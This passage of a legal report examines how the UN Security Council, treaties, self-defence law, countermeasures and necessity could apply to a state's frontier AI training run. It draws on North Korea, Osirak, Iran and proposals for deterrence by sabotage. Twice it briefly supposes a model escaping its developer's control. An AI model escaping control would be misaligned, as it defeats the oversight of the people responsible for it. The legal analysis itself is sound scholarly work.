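Bunn and Rhinelander go further and argue that the Council can forbid a withdrawal. The American and Soviet negotiators took most of the withdrawal clause from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, but added the requirements to notify the Council and give reasons. When Brazil complained that these additions restricted the right to leave, the Soviet delegate agreed, but justified them by the Council's responsibility for peace. This history shows that the negotiators expected the Council to review a withdrawal, but not that a withdrawal needs its approval. The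 Council's inaction in 2003 therefore did not keep North Korea in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The usual count of 191 parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes North Korea, according to Hiroshima for Peace, but the UN disarmament office says the parties hold "divergent views" on its status (quoted in Peace Depot, 2024). In May 2026 North Korea's envoy to the United Nations said the treaty would not bind his country under any circumstances (The Straits Times' *North Korea says it is not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty*).

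### What Resolution 1718 ordered

The dispute has mattered much less since 2006, when the UN Security Council demanded in *Resolution 1718* that North Korea retract its withdrawal. The Council also decided that North Korea "shall abandon all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes" and comply strictly with the obligations of the treaty's parties.

*Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test* (Paulus and Müller, 2006) explains that the Council copied duties from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty into the resolution rather than putting North Korea back into the treaty. Those duties bind North Korea through the UN Charter, whether or not its withdrawal from the treaty was valid. They are also harder to escape, because a state cannot withdraw from a resolution as it can from a treaty. The Council ordered North Korea to comply more directly than it had ordered Iraq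 in 1991, when it required Iraq to "accept" and "agree" to disarm.

The resolution also limited other states' freedom to trade with North Korea. All UN members had to stop supplying it with major weapons, listed nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. North Korea had to stop exporting the weapons and technology, and other states had to stop buying them. The ban also covered related training, advice and services. Members had to freeze the funds of people and companies that a new Council committee linked to the weapons programmes. For cargo inspections, the Council only called on states to cooperate, consistently with international law. Paulus and Müller conclude that this hardly allows a navy to board a foreign ship on the high seas without the flag state's permission.

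### From a threat to a binding order

Article 39 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat, and the Council can find one even if the state concerned has not broken any law. In 1992 the Council's members declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa such a threat, though no government had caused it. The Council could therefore declare an AI training run a threat even if the run was lawful when it began.

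Once the Council has found a threat, it can use Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade or communications. The measures the article lists are only examples. Under Article 25, members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Whether a paragraph of a resolution is binding depends partly on its wording, since "decides" normally signals a duty and "calls upon" usually signals a recommendation. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that lawyers should also look at the debates and at the Charter articles the Council invoked.

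Article 103 gives Charter duties priority over other treaties, and this worked against Libya in 1992. The United States and Britain wanted Libya to hand over two men accused of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya relied on an aviation treaty that allowed it to try the suspects itself, and asked the International Court of Justice for interim protection. Before the Court ruled, the Council ordered Libya to comply with the two governments' requests. The Court refused protection by eleven votes to five, because at that stage the duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the treaty. If State A had promised State C the weights by treaty and the Council then prohibited the transfer, State A would likewise have to keep them.

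The Council must act in accordance with the purposes and principles of the United Nations, which Paulus and Müller think include most peremptory rules. Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter also bars the organisation from intervening in essentially domestic matters, but it makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. State A could not defeat an order for such enforcement by arguing that a data centre on its own territory was a domestic matter.

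No court has a general power to review the Council's decisions, but courts can sometimes limit their effects. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the European measure that froze the funds of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a Council sanctions list, because he had no fair chance to defend himself. The ruling did not affect the Council's resolution, which European governments still had to obey under international law.

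### Whether joining the United Nations is consent

North Korea joined the United Nations in September 1991, when the Charter already gave the Security Council the power to make binding decisions. Paulus and Müller see no conflict between Resolution 1718, adopted in 2006, and the equality of states, because North Korea had freely accepted that power. On this view, the resolution fits the rule that states are bound by their own consent.

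This is weaker consent than signing a treaty on nuclear weapons or AI, because a government can read such a treaty before accepting it, while a state that joins the United Nations cannot know what the Council will order decades later. States also have little real choice about joining. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, and Indonesia, the only member to announce that it was leaving, resumed its seat in 1966 after less than two years. The five permanent members accepted much less risk than the other members because each can veto an order against itself.

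These objections would not excuse State A from obeying, because every member has accepted Article 25 in its present form, but they are a reason to read the Council's powers with some care. Members agreed to let the Council deal with threats to peace, so their consent offers less support for an order only weakly linked to such a threat.

### General rules for every state

Most of the Security Council's binding orders concern a particular country or conflict. But on 28 September 2001, after the 11 September attacks, the Council adopted Resolution 1373, which applies to all states and has no end date. It requires them to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' funds and deny terrorists shelter. Several of its duties came from a 1999 convention on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified and that was not yet in force. The Council thus made part of the convention binding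 on nearly 190 governments that had not joined it.

The Council did something similar in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, after the exposure of a network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. The resolution forbids states to support private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to secure dangerous materials and maintain effective export controls. Even governments that had joined no export control arrangement now had a legal duty to control some of their exports.

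Several governments, including India and Pakistan, objected that the Council was acting as a legislature through Resolution 1540. Fifteen states had written a permanent law for all the others without the negotiation and ratification that a treaty requires, and any permanent member could block its repeal. The critics thought the Council's emergency powers were meant for particular crises. Pakistan, then an elected member, still voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously.

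Defenders of the two resolutions can point out that Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace", which need not come from one country. Most states have also reported to the Council on how they carry out the resolutions. This makes it hard to argue that the resolutions are invalid. But both were aimed at private groups that almost every government opposed, and Resolution 1540 expressly leaves duties under existing weapons treaties unchanged, so they are weaker precedents for a rule about what governments themselves may develop.

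The Council was more cautious about a general rule on leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bunn and Rhinelander had suggested modelling such a resolution on Resolution 1540. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, but it did not prohibit withdrawal.

### A resolution on frontier models

The Council could combine the methods of these resolutions in a general rule on AI. In outline, it would have to take these steps:

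1. It determines that training very large models, or transferring their weights, without effective safeguards is a threat to international peace and security.
2. It states that it is acting under Chapter VII and taking measures under Article 41, so that nobody can read the resolution as permission to use force.
3. It decides that all states shall prohibit training runs above 10^26 operations on their territory unless a national authority has assessed and licensed them.
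4. It decides that all states shall prevent the transfer of the resulting weights, including by publication, to anyone without equivalent safeguards.
5. It creates a committee to revise the threshold, grant exemptions and list companies whose funds states must freeze.
6. It requires national reports and sets a date for reviewing the rule.

Finding that a threat exists would be the most contested step. In 2006 the Council was responding to an announced nuclear explosion and could cite its own earlier statements about proliferation. It has made no comparable finding about frontier AI, and researchers disagree about the danger. The Council does not need the proof a court would require, but governments that doubted its finding would be slow to change their laws.

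A narrower finding about models that give detailed help with biological weapons would have better support. Resolution 1540 may already cover some of them. Its export controls apply to "related materials", which include technology on national control lists that could be used to develop such weapons. If State A put a pathogen-design model on its list, that definition could cover the model. It would not cover a general-purpose model just because of its size.

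The Council could also order State A alone to suspend its run and observe the cap in the forty-one states' treaty. As with North Korea, the cap would then bind State A without making it a party, and State A could not end the obligation by giving notice. The Council took only five days to respond to the 2006 test, so it could easily issue an order during a run of 116 days. If the committee also listed State A's company, banks abroad would have to freeze the company's funds, and the company would struggle to pay for chips.

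Remote access needs its own clause because a ban on transferring weights would still let the company serve State C from its own data centre. The wording of the 2006 ban on services and technical assistance to North Korea would be suitable, though a ban on all model responses would affect hospitals and schools as well as armies.

### Whom the veto protects

Under Article 27, a Chapter VII resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may vote on enforcement measures, even those aimed at itself.

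The United States, China, Britain and France can therefore each block an order to stop a training run on their own territory. They can also protect other states, as the United States has done by repeatedly vetoing resolutions about Israel. A resolution addressed to "all states" would formally bind the permanent members too, but each could veto any later measure against itself for breaking the rule.

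The Council's treatment of nuclear weapons shows which states such a rule would bind. The five permanent members all have nuclear weapons, and they voted to order North Korea to give up its own. When India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the Council condemned the tests and called on both to stop their programmes, but it did not act under Chapter VII or impose sanctions. Unlike North Korea, neither had ever joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That difference explains some of the political reaction, but it did not limit the Council's power, because Article 39 does not require a prior breach of a treaty. Like India, State A has joined no relevant treaty. Whether it would avoid an order depends largely on whether a permanent member is willing to defend it.

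Defenders of the veto usually argue that the great powers would not have joined the United Nations without it, and that enforcement against one of them could cause a major war. These are good reasons not to expect its abolition. But the veto also prevents the Council from settling a contest in which the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are the main developers. If those two agreed on a cap, they could use the Council to extend it to everyone else, provided they won seven more votes and Russia, Britain and France did not veto it. Such a resolution would give the coalition in the November 2025 draft agreement the authority over non-parties that a treaty lacks.

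### An order that North Korea ignored

North Korea did not comply with Resolution 1718. It has tested six nuclear weapons since 2006 and probably has dozens of warheads. In September 2026, its vice foreign minister told the General Assembly that its nuclear status was permanently fixed, both physically and legally, according to The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026). The legal claim is wrong while Resolution 1718 remains in force, because breaching a duty does not end it, even after twenty years.

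Enforcement became harder after 28 March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that investigated breaches of the sanctions. The panel had reported to the Council since 2009, and the Council had renewed its mandate every year. Thirteen members voted for the 2024 renewal and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. Russia said the sanctions were outdated and should have an end date. Western governments replied that Russia wanted to hide its purchases of North Korean weapons for use in Ukraine. The sanctions prohibit such purchases.

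Russia, a permanent member of the Council, had ended the official investigations alone, but states' legal duties did not change. The sanctions continued because they had no end date and Russia could not lift them by itself. That October, eleven countries formed their own monitoring team, which can publish evidence but has no mandate from the Council.

An AI resolution could avoid this weakness by giving its inspectors a mandate that lasts as long as the rule, but new sanctions would still depend on the permanent members. Any one member could also block the resolution's committee, because the Council's sanctions committees work by consensus. If a member refused to lower the threshold as training methods improved, a cap of 10^26 operations would gradually cover fewer of the dangerous models.

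### What the Council has done about AI

The Council has held meetings on AI since July 2023, but it has not ordered any state to restrict a model. France chaired the most prominent meeting, on 23 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of the model-hosting company Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio briefed the members. Bengio told them that the Council faced "an unprecedented threat", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). His use of the word "threat" has no legal effect, because only the Council can make a finding under Article 39.

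Amodei wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). Governments could arrange all of this by treaty or political commitment. Bengio urged them to create binding international frameworks (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). At another Council debate on 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and a multilateral framework with independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). None of these proposals involves the Council imposing a cap on unwilling states.

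The positions of the two leading AI powers make such an order unlikely for now. In September the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border emergency measures. But he also accused unnamed major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly, the Russian publication CNews reported in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China might therefore support limits on training but veto a ban on transfers that kept advanced models out of its reach.

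Many other governments want more access to AI. In November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution that calls for wider access for developing countries and warns against monopolies. By CNews' count, 79 states voted for it, 57 voted against and 42 abstained. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December. The resolution would not oblige State A to share its weights even if it passed, but the support for it suggests that a Council ban on transfers would meet resistance. Elected Council members have no veto, but any seven members can block a resolution by withholding their votes.

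## The Osirak strike and proposals to sabotage AI training

If State A starts its training run and neither a treaty nor the Security Council stops it, State B may consider acting alone. It could bomb the data centre, sabotage the run over a network, or cut off trade to make the project more expensive. The closest precedents for bombing are attacks on nuclear facilities. Israel and the United States have defended such attacks as the only way to stop an enemy from getting a weapon it did not yet have.

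### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The only accepted exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and requires the defending state to report its actions to the Council. Under customary law, force used in self-defence must also be proportionate and necessary, so a state may not use it while peaceful means could still work.

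Lawyers disagree about how long a threatened state must wait before using force. On the strictest view, it must wait until an attack has occurred. Many governments also accept force against an imminent attack, known as anticipatory self-defence. The broadest view allows force against a more distant threat, but most international lawyers consider that untenable, according to the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, cited by Middle East Eye.

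The traditional test of imminence comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

### Israel's attack on Osirak

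On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor that Iraq had almost finished building near Baghdad. Five days later, Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, told the Security Council that the strike was self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. He said Iraq considered itself at war with Israel, would soon have enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, and could have nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s. He also said that diplomacy had failed, and that the reactor was due to start operating within weeks, after which bombing it would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad.

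Iraq replied that it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel had not, and had accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities. Sigvard Eklund, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, supported Iraq on the facts. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), he reported that inspectors had accounted in January for all the nuclear material, and explained how they would detect an attempt to divert uranium or secretly produce plutonium at the site.

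Blum had quoted the British jurist Humphrey Waldock, who thought it would be a "travesty" of the Charter's purposes to make a state wait for a first and perhaps fatal blow. Iraq's delegate then read out the sentences Blum had omitted, in which Waldock said that a state facing a grave menace must first turn to the United Nations. It could use force only if the organisation failed to act adequately and an attack was "manifestly imminent". The full passage supports anticipatory self-defence, but not the bombing of a reactor that had never operated.

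On 19 June the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487* (1981), which condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The resolution recognised every state's right to develop technology and nuclear power for peaceful purposes, found that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspection. It imposed no sanctions, which Iraq blamed on the American veto. Israel rejected the resolution.

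The United States voted for the resolution on the narrow ground that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes a broader American explanation from the same year, that a state's military capacity to injure or destroy another does not by itself justify defensive force. This statement helps State A because it concerns completed weapons, and a model in training is at an earlier stage.

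After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that they had missed. Defenders of the Osirak strike see this as proof that Israel was right to distrust the inspections, but it does not show that Iraq was about to attack in 1981. Some historians think the strike made Iraq pursue a bomb more seriously and more secretly.

### The strikes on Iran

Iran's record in June 2025 was worse than Iraq's had been. On 12 June the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found that Iran had breached its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, two days before Washington and Tehran were due to hold another round of talks, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities. Galbraith (2025), in *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, reports that American intelligence agencies had concluded early that year that Iran had not decided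 to build a weapon and was at least a year from fitting one to a missile.

Israel told the Security Council that this had been the last opportunity to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States claimed collective self-defence, the right to help another state defend itself, so its legal case depended largely on Israel's. Just Security points out that Israel's letter does not expressly mention self-defence or Article 51, although Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) treats it as a claim of anticipatory self-defence. Because the letter does not name the right it relies on, it is poor evidence that Israel claims a new legal rule.

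*Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by the military lawyer Michael Schmitt, is one of the more sympathetic analyses of Israel's strikes on Iran. Under his test, a state may strike first only if the enemy is committed to attacking, the enemy has the capability to do so, and the defender is about to lose its last chance to protect itself. He thinks the scale of a nuclear threat justifies some flexibility on each condition, and he calls both the argument for Israel and the argument against it "colorable". The main difficulty for Israel's case is that talks were already scheduled, which suggests that it still had time.

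In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, a Dutch professor of military law, finds no sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack and regards the strikes as preventive war. His firmer view is more convincing, because Schmitt's conditions restrict little if a hostile government's old speeches prove commitment and a weapon it might build later counts as capability.

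The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a longer war. In its letter to the Security Council, the United States called this action "necessary and proportionate" and presented it as part of a conflict already under way (McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*). Just Security rejects that argument because a ceasefire had ended the fighting in June 2025. Shortly before the new attack, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that Iran was not enriching uranium. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that the strikes were themselves an armed attack, so Iran's immediate response against Israeli and American forces began as lawful self-defence.

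### Whether silence changes the rule

Other governments reacted much less clearly than in 1981. At the Council's meeting on 22 June 2025, Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that the American strikes were lawful, and only Israel clearly supported them. Britain said it had not taken part and avoided the legal question. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that after the attack of February 2026, Canada and Australia said they supported American action to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, while Britain, France and Germany again stressed that they had not participated.

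Gill rejects the argument, which State B could make, that governments are coming to accept force against dangerous technology. Silence and expressions of understanding do not show that governments regard an act as lawful. Most lawyers also consider the ban on force peremptory, so an exception would need acceptance by nearly all states. The lack of a Security Council resolution proves little either, since the United States could veto one against itself, whereas in 1981 it voted for the resolution condemning its ally Israel for the Osirak strike.

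Gill accepts that governments sometimes tolerate an unlawful use of force in an emergency, and cites Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian reactor as a possible example. Syria had concealed the site, and both governments kept largely quiet about the attack. State A's training run is an openly licensed project, so State B could not count on the same reaction.

The June 2025 strikes also made Iran's nuclear programme harder to verify. According to Opinio Juris, inspectors lost access and could no longer account for about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An attack on State A's data centre could similarly destroy the chips while copies of the model's weights survived elsewhere, and State A would probably not admit State B's experts afterwards.

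### Why a training run is not an armed attack

Training takes place on State A's own territory and destroys nothing in State B. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that force must reach a certain scale and effect to count as an armed attack, and that supplying weapons to rebels in another country does not count as one. Giving model weights to State C, which has attacked nobody, is even further from an armed attack.

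State B would also have difficulty meeting Schmitt's conditions. State A has not committed itself to attacking anyone, and it cannot use the finished model until the run ends after 116 days. State B's best argument is that it may be running out of time, because no strike can undo the transfer once the company has copied the weights to State C. Israel similarly said it could not safely bomb Osirak once the reactor was operating. But State B would still need evidence of a coming attack, because without that requirement any state could lawfully bomb a rival's new factory the day before it opened.

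The 1996 opinion does not remove the requirement that a state suffer an armed attack before acting in self-defence. State B might cite it to argue that superintelligence would threaten its survival, because the Court left open whether a state could use nuclear weapons to save itself. But that passage concerns the weapons a state may use when it is entitled to defend itself.

State B could lawfully strike the data centre running the finished model if State A used the model for a cyberattack that killed many people in State B and the strike was necessary to stop the attack. Before training ended, State B would have a stronger claim that an attack was imminent if State A had stated a plan to disable State B's armed forces as soon as the model was finished, and reliable intelligence indicated that the model could do it. State B would still have to predict what an unfinished model could do.

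A model that escaped its developer's control would raise a different problem, because State A would not have attacked anyone. Some governments claim a right to use force against private armed groups if the state where they operate is unable or unwilling to stop them. Others reject this claim. State B would also have to extend the doctrine from people who intend an attack to software that nobody is directing.

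### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect major powers to threaten sabotage whether or not the law permits it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, calls the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It argues that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate them through superintelligence, and that governments, expecting this, would not try. A rival might act because it fears the other state's power or fears that the developers will lose control. The possible measures escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

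Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacking other countries' AI facilities. They say they are describing capabilities and incentives that states already have, and they compare their work to Cold War analysis of mutual assured destruction, in which the threat of nuclear retaliation discouraged either side from striking first. But their proposal goes beyond description, because they also suggest ways to make this kind of deterrence stable.

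The AI proposal differs legally from nuclear deterrence because a government would threaten to act before any attack, in response to what a rival is building, rather than threaten to retaliate after one. The Court said in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful if the force itself would be. State B would therefore breach the Charter by threatening to bomb a lawful training run, even if the threat worked and no bombing followed. Threatening milder sabotage would not break this rule, but State B would still need a justification for carrying out the sabotage.

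Critics also doubt that the threats would keep the peace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says deterrence has the advantage of slowing both sides, but questions whether large, well-funded projects would remain vulnerable to cyberattack. If developers made them secure, governments could only threaten missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers mutual sabotage a possible default outcome, but says it is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and stop it. A government that mistook an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance could start a war.

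In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explore an alternative, which is for the United States to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could make public commitments or limit what its systems can do. Hendrycks and his co-author Adam Khoja have argued that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest concede much of this for the hardest case, in which everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, because a promise made today may not bind a future government with far more to gain from breaking it. They think reassurance is more feasible if rivals are unsure that such power is possible. Analysts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who consider it most likely.

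Reassurance has the legal advantage of not requiring anyone to threaten force. If State A's president publicly and specifically promised not to use the model against State B, that promise could even legally bind State A.

### Countermeasures

State B may take countermeasures only if State A has already breached international law, for example by failing to assess the danger to other countries before licensing the training run. If State B was wrong about the breach, its response would be unlawful, even if it had acted in good faith.

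The conditions for a lawful countermeasure come from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility and the International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment in *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros*, a dispute about dams on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its part of the project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the water from their shared stretch of the river to its own canal and power plant. The Court found that Hungary had breached the treaty, but that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure because depriving Hungary of its fair share of the river was disproportionate.

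The injured state must first call on the other state to comply and should normally offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Its aim must be to make the other state comply, not to punish it, and it should choose reversible measures. If State A had skipped the assessment, State B could suspend an air transport agreement until State A carried one out. Temporarily interrupting the training run would be easier to defend than destroying the model, though State B would have to show that the interruption was proportionate and caused no damage serious enough to count as force.

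### Necessity

State B might instead plead necessity, which can excuse a breach even if the other state has done nothing wrong. Necessity is hard to establish, and Hungary failed to do so in the same Danube judgment. It argued that it had stopped work on the dams in 1989 because they endangered Budapest's drinking water and the river's ecology. The Court accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest, but it also required a "grave and imminent peril" that could be averted only by the act in question. A distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. The Court found that the dangers Hungary cited were too uncertain and that Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, such as treating the water.

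A state also cannot plead necessity if its action would seriously harm another state's essential interests or if it contributed to the emergency. State B would face the same problem of proof as Hungary, since researchers dispute the likelihood and timing of an AI catastrophe. If State B was training its own frontier models, State A could also argue that State B had helped create the race it now feared. Necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory rule, so it would not make bombing the data centre lawful.

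The plea might succeed, however, if tests showed that the model was about to escape, State A's government did not respond to warnings, and State B could briefly disconnect the data centre without damaging it. State B might still owe compensation for the company's losses.

### Whether entering a foreign network breaks the law

State B needs to invoke countermeasures or necessity only if its conduct would otherwise be unlawful. For cyber operations that cause no physical damage, this depends on whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can breach or only a principle behind more specific rules. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes how governments disagree on this question.

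France and the 55-member African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another state's territory violates sovereignty. Japan and most Western governments also require an effect such as physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is currently a separate rule in cyberspace and relies instead on the ban on coercive intervention. The United States has avoided a clear position.

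Suppose State B secretly copies the weights of State A's model. This breaks the law on the French and African view, but probably not on the others, since State A's system keeps working and State B hasn't forced it to change a policy. If State B shuts down the training cluster, State A loses functionality, so the Japanese position also supports finding a violation. State A could also argue that the shutdown was coercive intervention, because State B was trying to force it to abandon a lawful policy. The dispute about sovereignty therefore matters more for spying on a training run than for sabotaging it. A cyber operation that destroyed large numbers of chips would probably count as a use of force.

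The legal positions that leave American and British intelligence agencies free to enter foreign networks also leave those countries' own AI systems with little legal protection, which is the paradox in Kurosaki's title. In 2015 hackers took the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, and officials suspected China. A former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the theft "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki thinks a theft of model weights would be harder to describe this way, because the thief gains the capability itself. If the United States cannot call such a theft unlawful, it cannot take countermeasures.

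Kurosaki expects customary law to move towards the French and African position. He cites the number of governments that support it and the growing number that treat AI systems as national assets. He also notes that China and Russia deny intrusions instead of claiming a right to commit them, which leaves the rule intact. His evidence from export controls and security policies is weaker. A government can guard a secret closely without believing that a foreign spy who steals it breaks international law, and governments that still spy have reason to keep the two separate.

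Covert sabotage has limited value as a precedent for the same reason. The United States and Israel allegedly used the Stuxnet software against Iranian centrifuges between 2009 and 2010, but secret operations do little to establish a legal right if the states that carry them out do not claim one.

### Unfriendly but lawful measures

State B does not need to prove a breach to use retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that violate no legal obligation. Like a party to the November 2025 draft, it can refuse visas, end aid, expel State A's diplomats and, unless a trade treaty prevents it, stop selling State A chips. It may also be able to freeze the company's assets under its own law. Freezing State A's central bank reserves is more controversial because such assets are normally immune from foreign seizure.

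These measures may work too slowly. An embargo announced on the first day of the training run would not remove the 100,000 chips State A already has, although it could keep the company from getting replacements and make its next model harder to train. State B would have more influence before the run, while State A still needed its exports.
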